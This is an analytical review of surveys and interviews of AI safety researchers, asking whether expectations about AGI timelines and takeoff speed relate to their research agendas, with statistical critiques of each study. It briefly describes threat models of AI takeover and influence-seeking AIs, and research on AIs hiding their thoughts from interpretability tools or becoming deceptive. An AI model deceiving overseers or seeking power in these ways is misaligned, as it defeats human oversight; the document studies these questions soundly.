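The organisers also asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, and let respondents choose up to three of 14 options. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. About nine of the 58 respondents (15%) chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth.

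If everyone used all three choices, 3/14 of respondents (21%) would choose the average sub-field, so technical research was only somewhat less popular than average.

For a study of research agendas, the greater problem is that technical research was a single option, so a vote for it could mean support for theory, experiments or both. There are also too few votes to compare by timeline. Even if six of the nine votes came from the hypothetical earlier group of 24 and three from the later group of 35, the difference (25% against 9%) wouldn't be statistically significant.

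In memos written for the Summit, the organisers report, attendees debated whether automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the work, is a viable strategy. Some attendees treated it as one, while others questioned how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. A researcher's view on this affects whether they expect a fast takeoff to leave enough time for experiments, so the debate bears on research agendas more directly than the spending questions do. Because it took place in the memos and not in the survey, the survey results don't show how attendees' positions relate to their timelines.

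### Where the 2032 line came from

The organisers don't say why they divided the sample at 2032, or whether they had planned to before seeing the answers. That year is just below the median, so they may have wanted two groups of similar size. Choosing it for that reason would be harmless even after they had seen the data, because the choice would depend only on the dates and not on the answers about resources.

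An analyst could reasonably have divided this sample after any year from 2030 to 2035. Trying all six divisions and reporting the one with the clearest split would make a false positive more likely. If timelines and priorities were unrelated, at least one division would show a significant difference about one time in six, instead of the usual one in twenty.

The organisers probably chose misaligned AI for this comparison based on the results. They call its slightly negative average "perhaps the most surprising result for this audience" and say that it merits closer examination, then divide the respondents by timeline. This is a sensible way to explore a surprise, but respondents also rated at least four other categories, including AI-enabled bioterrorism and digital sentience, and a striking split in any of them might have received the same attention. As with AE Studio's finding about patience,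 the number of possible comparisons makes a single result less convincing.

Using each person's exact year would avoid having to choose a cutoff. It would also make better use of a small sample, because the two-group comparison treats 2033 and 2045 as the same answer. If answers are normally distributed, splitting people at the median reduces a correlation by about a fifth, which weakens a test about as much as losing a third of the respondents.

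### Timelines and estimates of risk

The organisers asked respondents for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The correlation between the exact year a person gave for AGI and their risk estimate was −0.25, so people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks.

The organisers don't report a confidence interval, but the Fisher transformation gives one. The transformed correlation is atanh(−0.25) ≈ −0.255, and the standard error for 59 people is 1/√56 ≈ 0.134. The 95% interval therefore runs from

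−0.255 − 1.96 × 0.134 ≈ −0.517 to −0.255 + 1.96 × 0.134 ≈ +0.007,

which converts back to correlations of about −0.48 and +0.01.

The interval only just includes zero, with a p-value of about 0.06. The data fit a correlation of −0.4 much better than one of +0.1, so they don't show that timelines and risk estimates are unrelated. But they are compatible with anything from a fairly strong relationship to almost none.

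Even if the true correlation is −0.25, differences in timelines would account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. If timelines have a standard deviation of about four years, as the published range of dates suggests, respondents who expect AGI a year later would give risk estimates about 1.5 percentage points lower on average. That is a small difference compared with the estimates' standard deviation of 24 points.

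Some of that variation comes from respondents reading the question differently. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment significantly more likely, and noted that disempowerment might not make the future bad. If these differences are unrelated to timelines, they weaken the measured correlation.

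The correlation also suggests that people with shorter timelines may want more resources devoted to misaligned AI because they think it is more dangerous, rather than because they think there is less time. An analyst with the individual answers could test this by comparing respondents who gave similar risk estimates but different timelines. The test would be imperfect because the risk question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, and one respondent attributed most of their estimate to nuclear war.

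The narrow range of AGI dates among respondents may also have weakened the correlation. A reader of the results pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders, and that those who worry about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't attend such a summit. If dates in the wider field were twice as spread out and the relationship were otherwise the same, Thorndike's correction for range restriction would change the correlation from −0.25 to −0.46. This only indicates how much the narrow range could matter, because nobody has measured the spread in the wider field.

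Another reader argued that the survey understated disagreement about timelines, and cited two forecasters at the AI Futures Project. For each of them, the dates by which superintelligence had a 10% and a 90% chance of existing were more than 130 years apart. Someone replied that each interval reflects one person's uncertainty, whereas the survey shows how people's median dates differ, which is what matters for a correlation.

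### Disputes over the sample and the question

One critic objected that the Summit had selected people who already shared a set of ideas, which the critic associated with effective altruism and with Constellation and Trajan House, two offices used by people in the field. The critic guessed that this group represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. One organiser accepted that the description was fair for an event about existential risk.

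Another reader thought this reply missed the point because other groups who care about existential risk think quite differently. The reader listed academic machine learning researchers, supporters of a pause, people at Anthropic, people who study multi-agent safety, and those around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as examples. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of these five groups were decently represented.

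MIRI is known for its theoretical work and for taking a very fast takeoff seriously. If few people who combine that interest in theory with that view of takeoff attended, a similar survey that did include questions about takeoff could miss much of any relationship that exists in the field between expecting a fast takeoff and favoring theoretical work.

*Summit on Existential Security 2023*, an announcement of an earlier Summit, describes plans for about 160 attendees, some of them chosen by a committee of eight advisers. If the 2026 Summit was about as large, the published answers come from a little over a third of those present. The reader who listed the missing groups doubted that everyone at such a large gathering was a leader, and thought that averaging their answers mixed the opinions of people with very different levels of influence.

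The first critic also worried that the organisers had shaped the answers. Their reading list included memos by well-known people urging more attention to AI-enabled human takeover. If attendees read the memos before answering, the high score for that category could partly reflect the memos' influence.

The organiser acknowledged that some people took the survey after seeing the memos and the agenda, which included talks on the same risk, but thought these had less influence than the critic suggested. The organisers highlighted certain memos only at first, and soon ranked memos by attendees' votes. Memos about risks from aligned AI received many votes, while some of the highlighted ones received fewer. The organiser had also heard disagreements about resources before the event. The organiser thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos, but did not have full data to confirm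 this.

The votes don't show whether the memos influenced the scores, because memos that persuade people also tend to attract votes. Comparing answers given before and after the memos appeared would be better evidence. If the earlier respondents gave human takeover similar scores, the memos probably had little effect.

The critic's remaining objection was that "on the current margin" has two plausible meanings. Some people may have assumed that total resources could grow and voted for more of nearly everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, where any increase had to come from another category. A vote from the second group for less spending on misaligned AI may only mean that other categories should come first. The organiser didn't address this in their reply.

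If people with short and long timelines were equally likely to assume a fixed budget, the ambiguity would mostly add noise. If they weren't, it could make the two groups appear to disagree when they don't. In a hypothetical example, everyone has the same priorities, but those who assume that resources can grow give misaligned AI +1 and those who assume a fixed budget give it −1. If 60% of the short-timeline group and 30% of the long-timeline group assume growth, their averages will be +0.2 and −0.4, although the groups differ only in how they read the question.

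As with AE Studio's approach ratings, subtracting each person's average score across all categories would remove much of this effect. It would also show whether people with longer timelines rank misaligned AI below their other priorities, which is closer to what the split seems to mean.

### When leaders themselves mentioned takeoff

Takeoff comes up in an earlier survey, but only in respondents' explanations. In 2023, Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism helped to survey AI safety experts before the Meta Coordination Forum. The survey went to 54 experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and Redwood Research, and 19 answered. The respondents were evenly balanced between technical and governance work.

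One question was whether the next one to two years were so important that the field should "sprint", for example by spending its money quickly, or whether it should pace itself because its work would stay equally important for five to ten years. About eight respondents favoured pacing. Four or five thought the next one to two years were especially important for the field as a whole, and about five thought the next few months were especially important for policy.

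Respondents gave short timelines as a reason to sprint and slow takeoff as a reason to pace. The question had offered short timelines as a possible reason but hadn't mentioned takeoff, so at least one respondent raised takeoff speed unprompted and considered it relevant to how the field should use its resources.

This is some evidence that leaders connect takeoff with strategy, but the summary doesn't report how many gave that reason or what kind of work they did. Pacing is also compatible with either agenda, since a funder who expects a slow takeoff might save money for experiments on later models or give a theorist a ten-year grant.

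Justen and colleagues compared technical and governance specialists, with eleven people in each group, including three who did both kinds of work. They compared the groups' views on which kinds of people the field should recruit and how it should relate to effective altruism, but not their answers to the question about sprinting. They warned that differences between groups this small might not mean much. They also described the results as the views of experts well known to experienced staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, not of the whole field.

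### Timelines and goals in AI governance

A larger survey, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), included a question about timelines and a detailed list of priorities, but the priorities were for AI governance, which concerns the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Rethink Priorities sent it to 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about governance from a longtermist perspective, one that gives great weight to humanity's long-term future. In October and November 2022, 107 of them (47%) responded.

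Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than reducing the risk of AI accidents but less specific than a particular project. The organisation's example from global health is developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. Respondents could also suggest other goals. They estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and said when they expected transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

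The topics listed in the announcement don't include takeoff speed. The closest is respondents' "theory of victory", or main plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI and get good long-term results. Some plans depend on takeoff speed, such as one for governments to watch the first human-level systems and then agree on rules, which assumes they will have time to act. But someone might favour this plan as humanity's best hope while expecting a takeoff too fast for it to work, so these answers don't reliably show what respondents expect about takeoff.

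The announcement, by MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), describes the questions but does not report whether timelines were related to preferred goals. The results are in a separate summary, which people at first had to request. In July 2023, MichaelA opened it to anyone with the link, but a policy on sharing its contents still applied.

A survey of 107 people could reliably detect a correlation of about 0.27 between timelines and support for one goal chosen in advance. If an analyst tested all 53 goals with a Bonferroni correction, a correlation would have to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant.

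Even a clear result would not show how alignment researchers choose their work. Governance specialists who expect transformative AI soon might prefer goals that governments can achieve under existing laws, while those who expect it later might prefer to build new institutions. This resembles the choice between quick experiments and slow theory in alignment research, but political calendars and public opinion don't affect mathematics the way they affect governance.

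Rethink Priorities also ran the survey before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One of the survey's authors later commented that the release and other events had changed governance work so much that readers might notice odd omissions in the list of goals.

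## Surveys of staff at AI safety organisations

A few surveys reached staff at AI safety organisations more widely than the Summit did. They record where respondents work, or whether they do technical or strategy work, but not their research agendas, so an analyst has to infer the agendas from those answers. Most date from 2020 to 2023, so they show what staff believed before the current generation of AI systems.

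### Five scenarios for catastrophe

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, invited 135 people to fill in an online questionnaire. Most worked at organisations that study AI safety or governance, including MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research centre at Oxford University. Of those invited, 75 answered (56%). They had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then give the probability that it had happened in each of these ways:

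- "Superintelligence": a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The name comes from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.
- Influence-seeking: developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and the AIs fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- Easy-to-measure goals: AIs pursue targets that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future.
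- War: developments in AI worsen a war between humans.
- Misuse: people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe.

A sixth option covered everything else.

The word "quickly" in the Superintelligence scenario implies a fast takeoff, but the scenario also requires a single system with hostile goals. A researcher who expects a three-month takeoff in which several companies' systems advance together should therefore give it a low probability. A researcher who expects a single company to pull far ahead in three months and then seize power with an obedient AI should also give it a low probability, because that is misuse.

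Respondents disagreed widely about this scenario. The middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and at least one person gave 70% or more. On average, answers were 13 percentage points from the mean, compared with about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option. The other scenarios had a similar spread, and the medians for all five were between 10% and 12.5%. Few people felt sure of their answers, and the median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

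In the same survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the Superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warn against reading this as a loss of belief in fast takeoff, because respondents may have come to think that other catastrophes are more likely to happen first.

A numerical example supports the warning. Suppose a researcher gives a Superintelligence catastrophe an 8% chance and all other AI catastrophes 2% in total. If a catastrophe happens, she should think it 80% likely to be Superintelligence. She then reads about war, misuse and influence-seeking, and raises her estimate for the other catastrophes to 12%. Her answer falls to 8/20, or 40%, although she thinks fast takeoff is as likely as before. Many respondents may have changed their answers in a similar way, since almost all the alternatives had become prominent only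 in the previous four years or so.

If beliefs about takeoff shaped people's answers, those who doubted fast takeoff might have given less probability to the Superintelligence scenario and more to the scenarios with many AIs, which would produce a clear negative correlation between the two. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked in a comment whether any of the scenarios were strongly correlated, and Clarke replied that he saw only weak correlations between some of them. He added that they might have been stronger if the survey hadn't told people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

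A weak negative correlation would mean little here. If each person's six answers add up to 100%, raising one means lowering another. The total never varies, so if all six answers have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then 6σ² + 30ρσ² = 0, and ρ = −0.2. The answers would have this average correlation even if respondents had no view about takeoff.

### Technical and policy researchers

Clarke and colleagues published only a short version of their results, but the blogger Scott Alexander described more of them in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021). He reported a slight tendency for respondents to worry more about scenarios close to their own field. Those in government or policy were more concerned about war and misuse, while technical respondents were more concerned about failures to solve hard optimisation problems. He estimated the difference from graphs as something like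 10% versus 15%.

The five-point difference between the two groups is small, but these surveys rarely report a relationship between the kind of work people do and the future they expect. If the groups were equal in size and the answers had a standard deviation of about 17 points, the difference would correspond to a correlation of about 0.15. With 75 respondents, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.36.

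The comparison also puts all technical researchers in one group, so it can't show whether takeoff views vary with alignment agenda. Theorists and empirical researchers could hold opposite views without affecting the result. Any difference between the groups could arise because people choose a field based on the risks that worry them, or because they come to worry about the risks they read about at work.

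Maxime Riché, a commenter, matched each scenario with a field that might prevent it and concluded that work on cooperation would be only half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and each scenario involved more than one field. Better cooperation, for instance, could make both war and misaligned AI less likely.

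The scenario someone fears most also doesn't reliably indicate their research agenda, because people with very different agendas can want to prevent the same AI takeover.

### Estimates of risk by employer

In May 2021, Bensinger sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, as well as to people who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four people, or about 38%, answered. He reported the results in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021).

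Respondents to the survey estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical AI safety research, and how likely this was because AI systems hadn't done what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers were 20% and 30% respectively. Respondents could also tick boxes to say they had done a lot of technical safety research, or a lot of governance or strategy work, and could name their employer.

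Bensinger released the anonymised answers and left the analysis to others. The breakdown below covers the question about AI systems not doing what people wanted, and excludes one person who gave ranges instead of single numbers.

| Group | Respondents | Median | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 66%, 98% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 43% | 6%, 50% |
| CHAI | 2 | 39% | 15%, 63% |
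| OpenAI | 6 | 26% | 2%, 30% |
| FHI | 10 | 15% | 10%, 56% |
| No employer given | 16 | 35% | 3%, 95% |
| Technical research only | 26 | 35% | 2%, 98% |
| Strategy research only | 10 | 17% | 6%, 95% |

Technical researchers gave a higher mean risk estimate than strategy researchers (42% versus 32%). But the correlation between type of work and risk estimate is only 0.17, with a confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.47. Excluding the four technical researchers who named MIRI as their employer removes more than half of the gap.

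Of the 27 respondents who named an employer, five named MIRI, and they gave the five highest estimates. Five people picked at random from the 27 would have about a 1 in 80,000 chance of being the five highest. Employer accounts for about 61% of the variance across all 27 estimates, but only about 11% among respondents from the other four organisations, slightly less than the 14% that chance would produce with groups of these sizes.

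Some of that contrast could come from who chose to name an employer. Respondents who named none gave estimates of up to 95%, and if a few of them worked at OpenAI or FHI, the gap between MIRI and the rest would close. Bensinger also suggested that his own job might have affected the answers, since respondents knew that he thought the risk was high. He checked whether MIRI staff had been more likely to respond. They made up 15% of the people he invited and 19% of those who named an employer, a small difference.

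The survey had no question about takeoff, so this result does not directly support the predicted link, even though MIRI combines theoretical work with a belief in fast takeoff. Someone can give a high estimate without expecting a fast takeoff. A MIRI researcher who answered 26% and 66% gave three reasons, all of which could apply in a takeoff lasting twenty years: developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, aligned systems might always be less capable and so lose out to competitors, or alignment might be impossible.

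In a comment closer to the dispute about research agendas, an OpenAI researcher wrote that their answer about technical research depended on whether it included research done while building AGI. They were much more optimistic about ten thousand researchers spending 200 years carefully building the first AGI than about the same people spending 200 years on research and then handing over a blueprint, because the builders might not follow it. This reason for doubting research done in advance does not depend on how long takeoff lasts.

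These data can't show whether takeoff expectations correlate with agendas, because they include neither. They can show how far estimates of risk vary with type of work and employer, and they help check impressions. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would give more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unsolved technical problems. Among the technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations, 11 of 19 (58%) did. He thought that opinion had partly shifted since he made the prediction in 2017, but also that the prediction had probably been too confident.

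The probabilities themselves are less trustworthy than the differences between groups. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the median respondent to Clarke and colleagues' survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, even though that survey also counted war and misuse. MIRI's larger share of Bensinger's sample doesn't explain the difference, since his median is still 30% without its staff. The answer format may explain some of it. Bensinger let respondents give any probability, while Clarke and colleagues offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

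### Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team

In 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team reviewed 43 arguments by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky for why AGI would probably lead to disaster. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) reports how far they agreed with each, along with unsigned comments. Victoria Krakovna, a member of the team who posts as Vika, later included it in a collection, *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022).

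This survey has what the others lack, statements about the speed of progress and about having only one attempt.

| Argument | Responses |
|---|---|
| AI won't stop at human ability or human learning speed | Among the arguments with most agreement |
| Alignment has to work on a "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence | The four people who commented all mostly agreed, with reservations |
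| Operating at a highly intelligent level is a drastic shift from operating at a lower one | The one published comment mostly disagreed |
| Many alignment problems won't appear naturally until AI is dangerous | Among the most disputed, with comments from "mostly agree" to "mostly disagree" |
| Fast capability gains are likely and may break many safeguards at once | Among the most disputed, with comments from "agree" to "unclear" |

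On fast gains, one person expected AI development and the world to "get very crazy very fast" once AI was roughly human-level. Another didn't think fast gains were likely, but agreed that they would break safeguards if they happened. A third mostly agreed and added that fast progress need not be discontinuous. The team listed whether capabilities would increase smoothly as one crux of its disagreements.

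The team was much less divided on the possible implications for its own work, which included mechanistic interpretability, better monitoring of capabilities, feedback on an AI's reasoning process as well as its results, experiments on whether AIs learn to hide their thoughts from interpretability tools, and work on cooperation to avoid unaligned AGI. In a later review of the post, its author wrote that the team was working on "basically all of these things". Apart from the work on cooperation, these are mostly empirical projects.

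The respondents mostly accept the "first critical try" argument, yet they plan many experiments. Their comments on a related argument, that some problems will first appear only in fully dangerous situations, explain why. One wrote that researchers can create analogous examples before the critical attempt, and another that they can usefully study such problems in safe settings. If so, having only one real attempt is a reason to do more experiments beforehand. A theorist who accepts the "first critical try" argument but doubts that these problems can be usefully studied in advance could reach the opposite conclusion.

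Another of the team's cruxes was whether AI would become useful for alignment research before it became capable of advanced deception. In the later review, the author thought deception had so far lagged a little behind usefulness, though this could change. Someone who expects deception to keep lagging has a reason to try using AI in alignment research even if takeoff is fast.

These explanations come from separate comments, and readers can't check whether they describe the same people. The published tables sort the answers to each argument from agreement to disagreement, so a column doesn't show one person's answers. It is therefore unclear whether the respondents who expected fast gains also accepted the argument about a critical attempt. Readers also can't tell what any of the eight was working on.

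The ratings are also ambiguous. People often agreed with an argument but not with how much it added to the risk, and some recorded this as "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* recommends rating the statement and its implications separately. Separate ratings would also help a study of research agendas, since a belief about takeoff should influence someone's work only if they think it matters for safety.

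Despite the disagreement in 2022, Shah and colleagues assume in Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to AGI safety that modest increases in inputs won't produce large jumps in capability. An organisation can adopt an assumption like this for planning while its staff continue to disagree about it. An analyst who treated the paper as a record of each employee's beliefs would find that expectations matched the agenda perfectly, but the employees themselves might disagree.

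### Timelines at Conjecture

*Conjecture internal survey* (Conjecture, 2023) covers 23 employees from different teams at Conjecture, a London alignment company, who responded in April 2023. They estimated the probability of human extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and when AGI would arrive, using a definition of AGI from Metaculus.

The survey had no questions about takeoff or about having only one attempt. Eighteen people gave a usable AGI date. Their medians ranged from 2027 to 2035, and the most common were 2030 and 2035. The dates by which they gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving varied far more, from 2029 to 2300.

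These medians may understate how much the staff's views differed. Respondents entered their forecasts on a Metaculus-style chart and probably knew that Metaculus's own median was 2031, and Conjecture thinks this anchored them. Anchoring narrows the spread of forecasts, which makes correlations with other answers harder to detect.

Conjecture staff put the chance of extinction or disempowerment because humans couldn't control AI at a median of 70% and a mean of 59%. Nobody gave less than 10%, and a few gave more than 80%. The question had no time limit. The estimates allowed for any benefit from Conjecture's own safety work, so staff may have agreed about the danger but differed about how much their work would help.

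Conjecture doesn't connect any of these answers to its research. Its median matched the median of the five MIRI respondents in 2021, although the questions differed. MIRI was best known for theory, while Conjecture later published a roadmap for what it calls cognitive software, so organisations whose staff give high estimates of risk can evidently have quite different plans for reducing it.

### What disagreement within a team can show

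In the DeepMind answers, some members of a team with a largely shared research programme thought fast capability gains were likely, and at least one did not. This is evidence against the idea that takeoff expectations largely determine which agenda people choose, because if they did, colleagues with the same agenda would have similar expectations.

How much this counts depends on how strong the proposed link is. Suppose there are two agendas and the spread of expectations is the same within each. If r is the correlation between agenda and expected takeoff speed, then

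spread within an agenda / spread across the field = √(1 − r²),

where spread means the standard deviation.

| Correlation | Spread within each agenda, compared with the whole field |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.7 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 44% |

If the correlation between research agenda and takeoff expectations were 0.9, people who shared an agenda would differ in their expectations less than half as much as the field does, and a team split over fast gains would be surprising. They would differ almost as much as everyone else if the correlation were 0.3. Disagreement within a team is therefore evidence against a very strong correlation but provides little evidence about a moderate one, which is what researchers would be looking for in most surveys of this size.

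Eight answers are also too few to measure the spread well. Even if they were a random sample from a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be between about two-thirds and twice the measured value. No other group has rated the same arguments, so the spread across the field is unknown.

The argument also assumes that the team shares an agenda, which is only partly true of DeepMind. If the person who expected things to get crazy very fast was developing theory and the sceptic about fast gains was running experiments, their disagreement would fit the predicted link between takeoff expectations and research agendas. The list of implications makes this seem unlikely, but it describes the team's work as a whole, not each member's.

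Agreement within a team would be hard to interpret. A founder who expects AGI soon will probably attract employees who do too, and colleagues who talk every day may come to share opinions. Both would make views on AGI more alike within an organisation than outside it, even if nobody had chosen a research agenda because of their expectations.

A survey of one team with a single agenda can't show whether takeoff expectations correlate with research agendas, because everyone's agenda is the same. A team survey could avoid this by recording each member's own project alongside their answers, but a sample of eight people would reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.85 or more, and a sample of 23 only one of about 0.56 or more. To detect weaker correlations, several organisations would have to ask the same questions and pool the individual answers.

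The DeepMind post's author had hoped for something like that. In the later review, she wrote that a few people had asked for the template but no other group seemed to have run the survey. She hadn't surveyed the current DeepMind team, but expected its overall pattern of agreement to be the same or to have moved somewhat towards disagreement with Yudkowsky.

### More recent surveys

No organisation appears to have published a comparable survey of its alignment staff in 2025 or 2026. The February 2026 survey of Summit attendees is more recent, but it covers leaders and doesn't report results by employer.

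*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI safety researchers, other AI researchers and AI engineers to find where these groups agree and disagree, and which arguments about AI safety they find persuasive. The survey was emailed to 1,090 people who had at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role or had published a peer-reviewed paper, and about 10% responded.

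The survey's three groups are too broad for a study of alignment agendas, because "safety researchers" includes both theorists and empirical researchers who work on safety. The survey also measured familiarity with theoretical safety research, but this doesn't establish what respondents work on. An interpretability researcher can know agent foundations well and have chosen to work on something else, for reasons that may or may not involve takeoff.

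## What researchers say in interviews about their expectations

Interviews usually reach fewer people than surveys, but interviewees can explain how they formed their expectations. Those explanations matter because expectations and research agendas could be correlated for several reasons, only some of which involve researchers choosing work to suit the takeoff they expect.

### Frontier companies and universities

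Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven through literature searches, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and other interviewees' recommendations. Seven interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable language models, and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

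The two largest groups disagreed about how AI would become able to do AI research. Frontier-company researchers mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such ideas in advance. But a professor described progress as a huge automated search through the choices that affect a model's performance, and saw no obstacle to AI doing a PhD student's work.

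In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay about the same interviews, Field (2026) reports that 12 of the 21 people who clearly addressed the question expected current scaling trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers.

A clear path to automated research doesn't imply a fast takeoff, because other bottlenecks could slow progress. Interviewees mentioned computing power as a limit in 11 interviews, and 16 of the 25 expressed some scepticism about explosive growth. One frontier-company researcher expected gradual change. According to Field, interviewees accepted that AI can improve AI development but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound into a runaway process. The contrast between companies and universities therefore mostly concerns how takeoff would begin, and has less to do with how long it would last.

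The contrast is also uncertain because the groups are so small. If six of the seven company researchers and three of the nine academics had seen a clear path, the difference would fall just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). Recruitment may also have widened the contrast. The literature search was for authors who had defended or criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion, and the interviewers asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them.

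The first author identified the themes without a second person checking them. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then read the transcripts one at a time and sorted the interviewees into positions for the charts. The example prompt that Field and colleagues published includes the type of organisation the interviewee worked for. If the prompt about the path to automated research also included this, Claude could have interpreted vague answers based on what company researchers or academics typically think, which would exaggerate the contrast between the two groups.

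Field and colleagues interviewed AI researchers in general and didn't classify them by alignment agenda. The interviews opened with questions about what had brought each person to their research and what motivated them, so the transcripts may contain some information about agendas. But Field and colleagues don't relate those answers to people's expectations. A later analyst may not be able to either, because the team promised in the consent script to delete even the anonymised transcripts once the research was complete.

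### Why the two groups might disagree

Interviewees explained the divide in several ways:

- **Direct experience.** A former company researcher thought the main difference was having seen from the inside how fast AI had improved, and how earlier objections had turned out to be wrong.
- **Workplace culture.** Company researchers said that their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough.
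- **Professional risk.** One PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought that academics also feared for their funding.
- **Commercial incentives.** More sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies depend on investors and so have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.
- **Choice of employer.** Some company researchers said that strong believers often leave academia to join the companies.

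If direct experience is the main cause of the difference, company researchers base their expectations on evidence from their work that academics lack. If people who already expect fast progress choose to join companies, their expectations came before the work. Academics may also privately expect faster progress than they admit because saying so is professionally risky, although anonymity should have made it easier for them to be frank.

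Former employees might help separate these causes, because they had the direct experience but have left the company's culture. Field and colleagues describe the views of the four in their sample as mixed. Mixed views fit almost any of the explanations, since someone might have left because they stopped believing in rapid progress, or might have left before the most impressive progress happened.

The divide may also have changed since 2025. Field reports that AI systems have passed some of the milestones interviewees named, and that 1,224 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". Academics who were waiting for those milestones may have changed their minds, while the company researchers' views needed less revision.

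### What 17 AI safety experts said

An older set of interviews is closer to the dispute about alignment research. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) reports conversations with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked when they expected human-level AI, defined as AI that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human, and which research direction or other activity would most reduce existential risk. The answers to the second question are approach ratings, but the introduction also lists the interviewees by name and job, which gives some idea of what each one worked on.

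The experts gave dates for human-level AI with varying confidence. Daniel Filan, then a PhD candidate at CHAI, thought it could arrive within ten years and would find it "pretty weird" if it were more than a hundred years away. McLean doesn't compare these dates with the research that the experts favoured.

Takeoff wasn't among the standard questions, but it came up in some interviews. Four people thought a hard takeoff was likely, and one thought it unlikely. In a hard takeoff, AI that can do AI research leads to superintelligence within months, days or even hours. McLean didn't discuss every subject with everyone, so these are minimum counts, and the other twelve people could have held any view.

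Six people favoured mechanistic interpretability and two opposed it. Four favoured black-box evaluations, which test a model through its outward behaviour, and four favoured governance research.

Three of the experts described the point at which AI can do AI research as a critical threshold, but they favoured different work.

| Expert | Expected length of the transition | Favoured research |
|---|---|---|
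| Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy | Several months to a couple of years | More black-box evaluations relative to interpretability |
| David Krueger, an academic and co-author of Field's interview study | Highly plausible that it takes under a month | Work that shows policymakers why AI needs governance |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | No length given | Mechanistic interpretability, and empirical work generally |

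Krueger gave the shortest takeoff estimate of the three, but he prioritized governance rather than theory. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that researchers who agree about the threshold can have very different priorities.

Cotra thought black-box evaluations could provide up to 85% of what was needed. She thought interpretability might provide everything if researchers made breakthroughs, but said, "I don't think we necessarily have the time." This is the clearest link in the interviews between an expectation and a research preference, though her remark could refer to a short timeline, a fast takeoff or both. A survey that grouped these two kinds of empirical work together would not show this preference.

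Others used their expectations to argue for or against slowing AI development. Ben Cottier, then a researcher at Epoch AI, wanted to slow it because he wasn't optimistic about finding good alignment strategies and thought researchers needed time to try enough approaches. Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability research at EleutherAI, argued against a pause because she thought it would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on weak models and make a hard takeoff more likely once it ended.

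By February 2024, Hubinger thought the best work was "all empirical" because models had become much smarter, a reason that had nothing to do with takeoff. He defended MIRI's earlier theoretical research by saying that highly capable general-purpose models didn't exist then, so there was little to experiment on. Two other experts wanted to focus on the possibility that human-level AI would resemble current language models, however likely that was, because researchers can study those models now.

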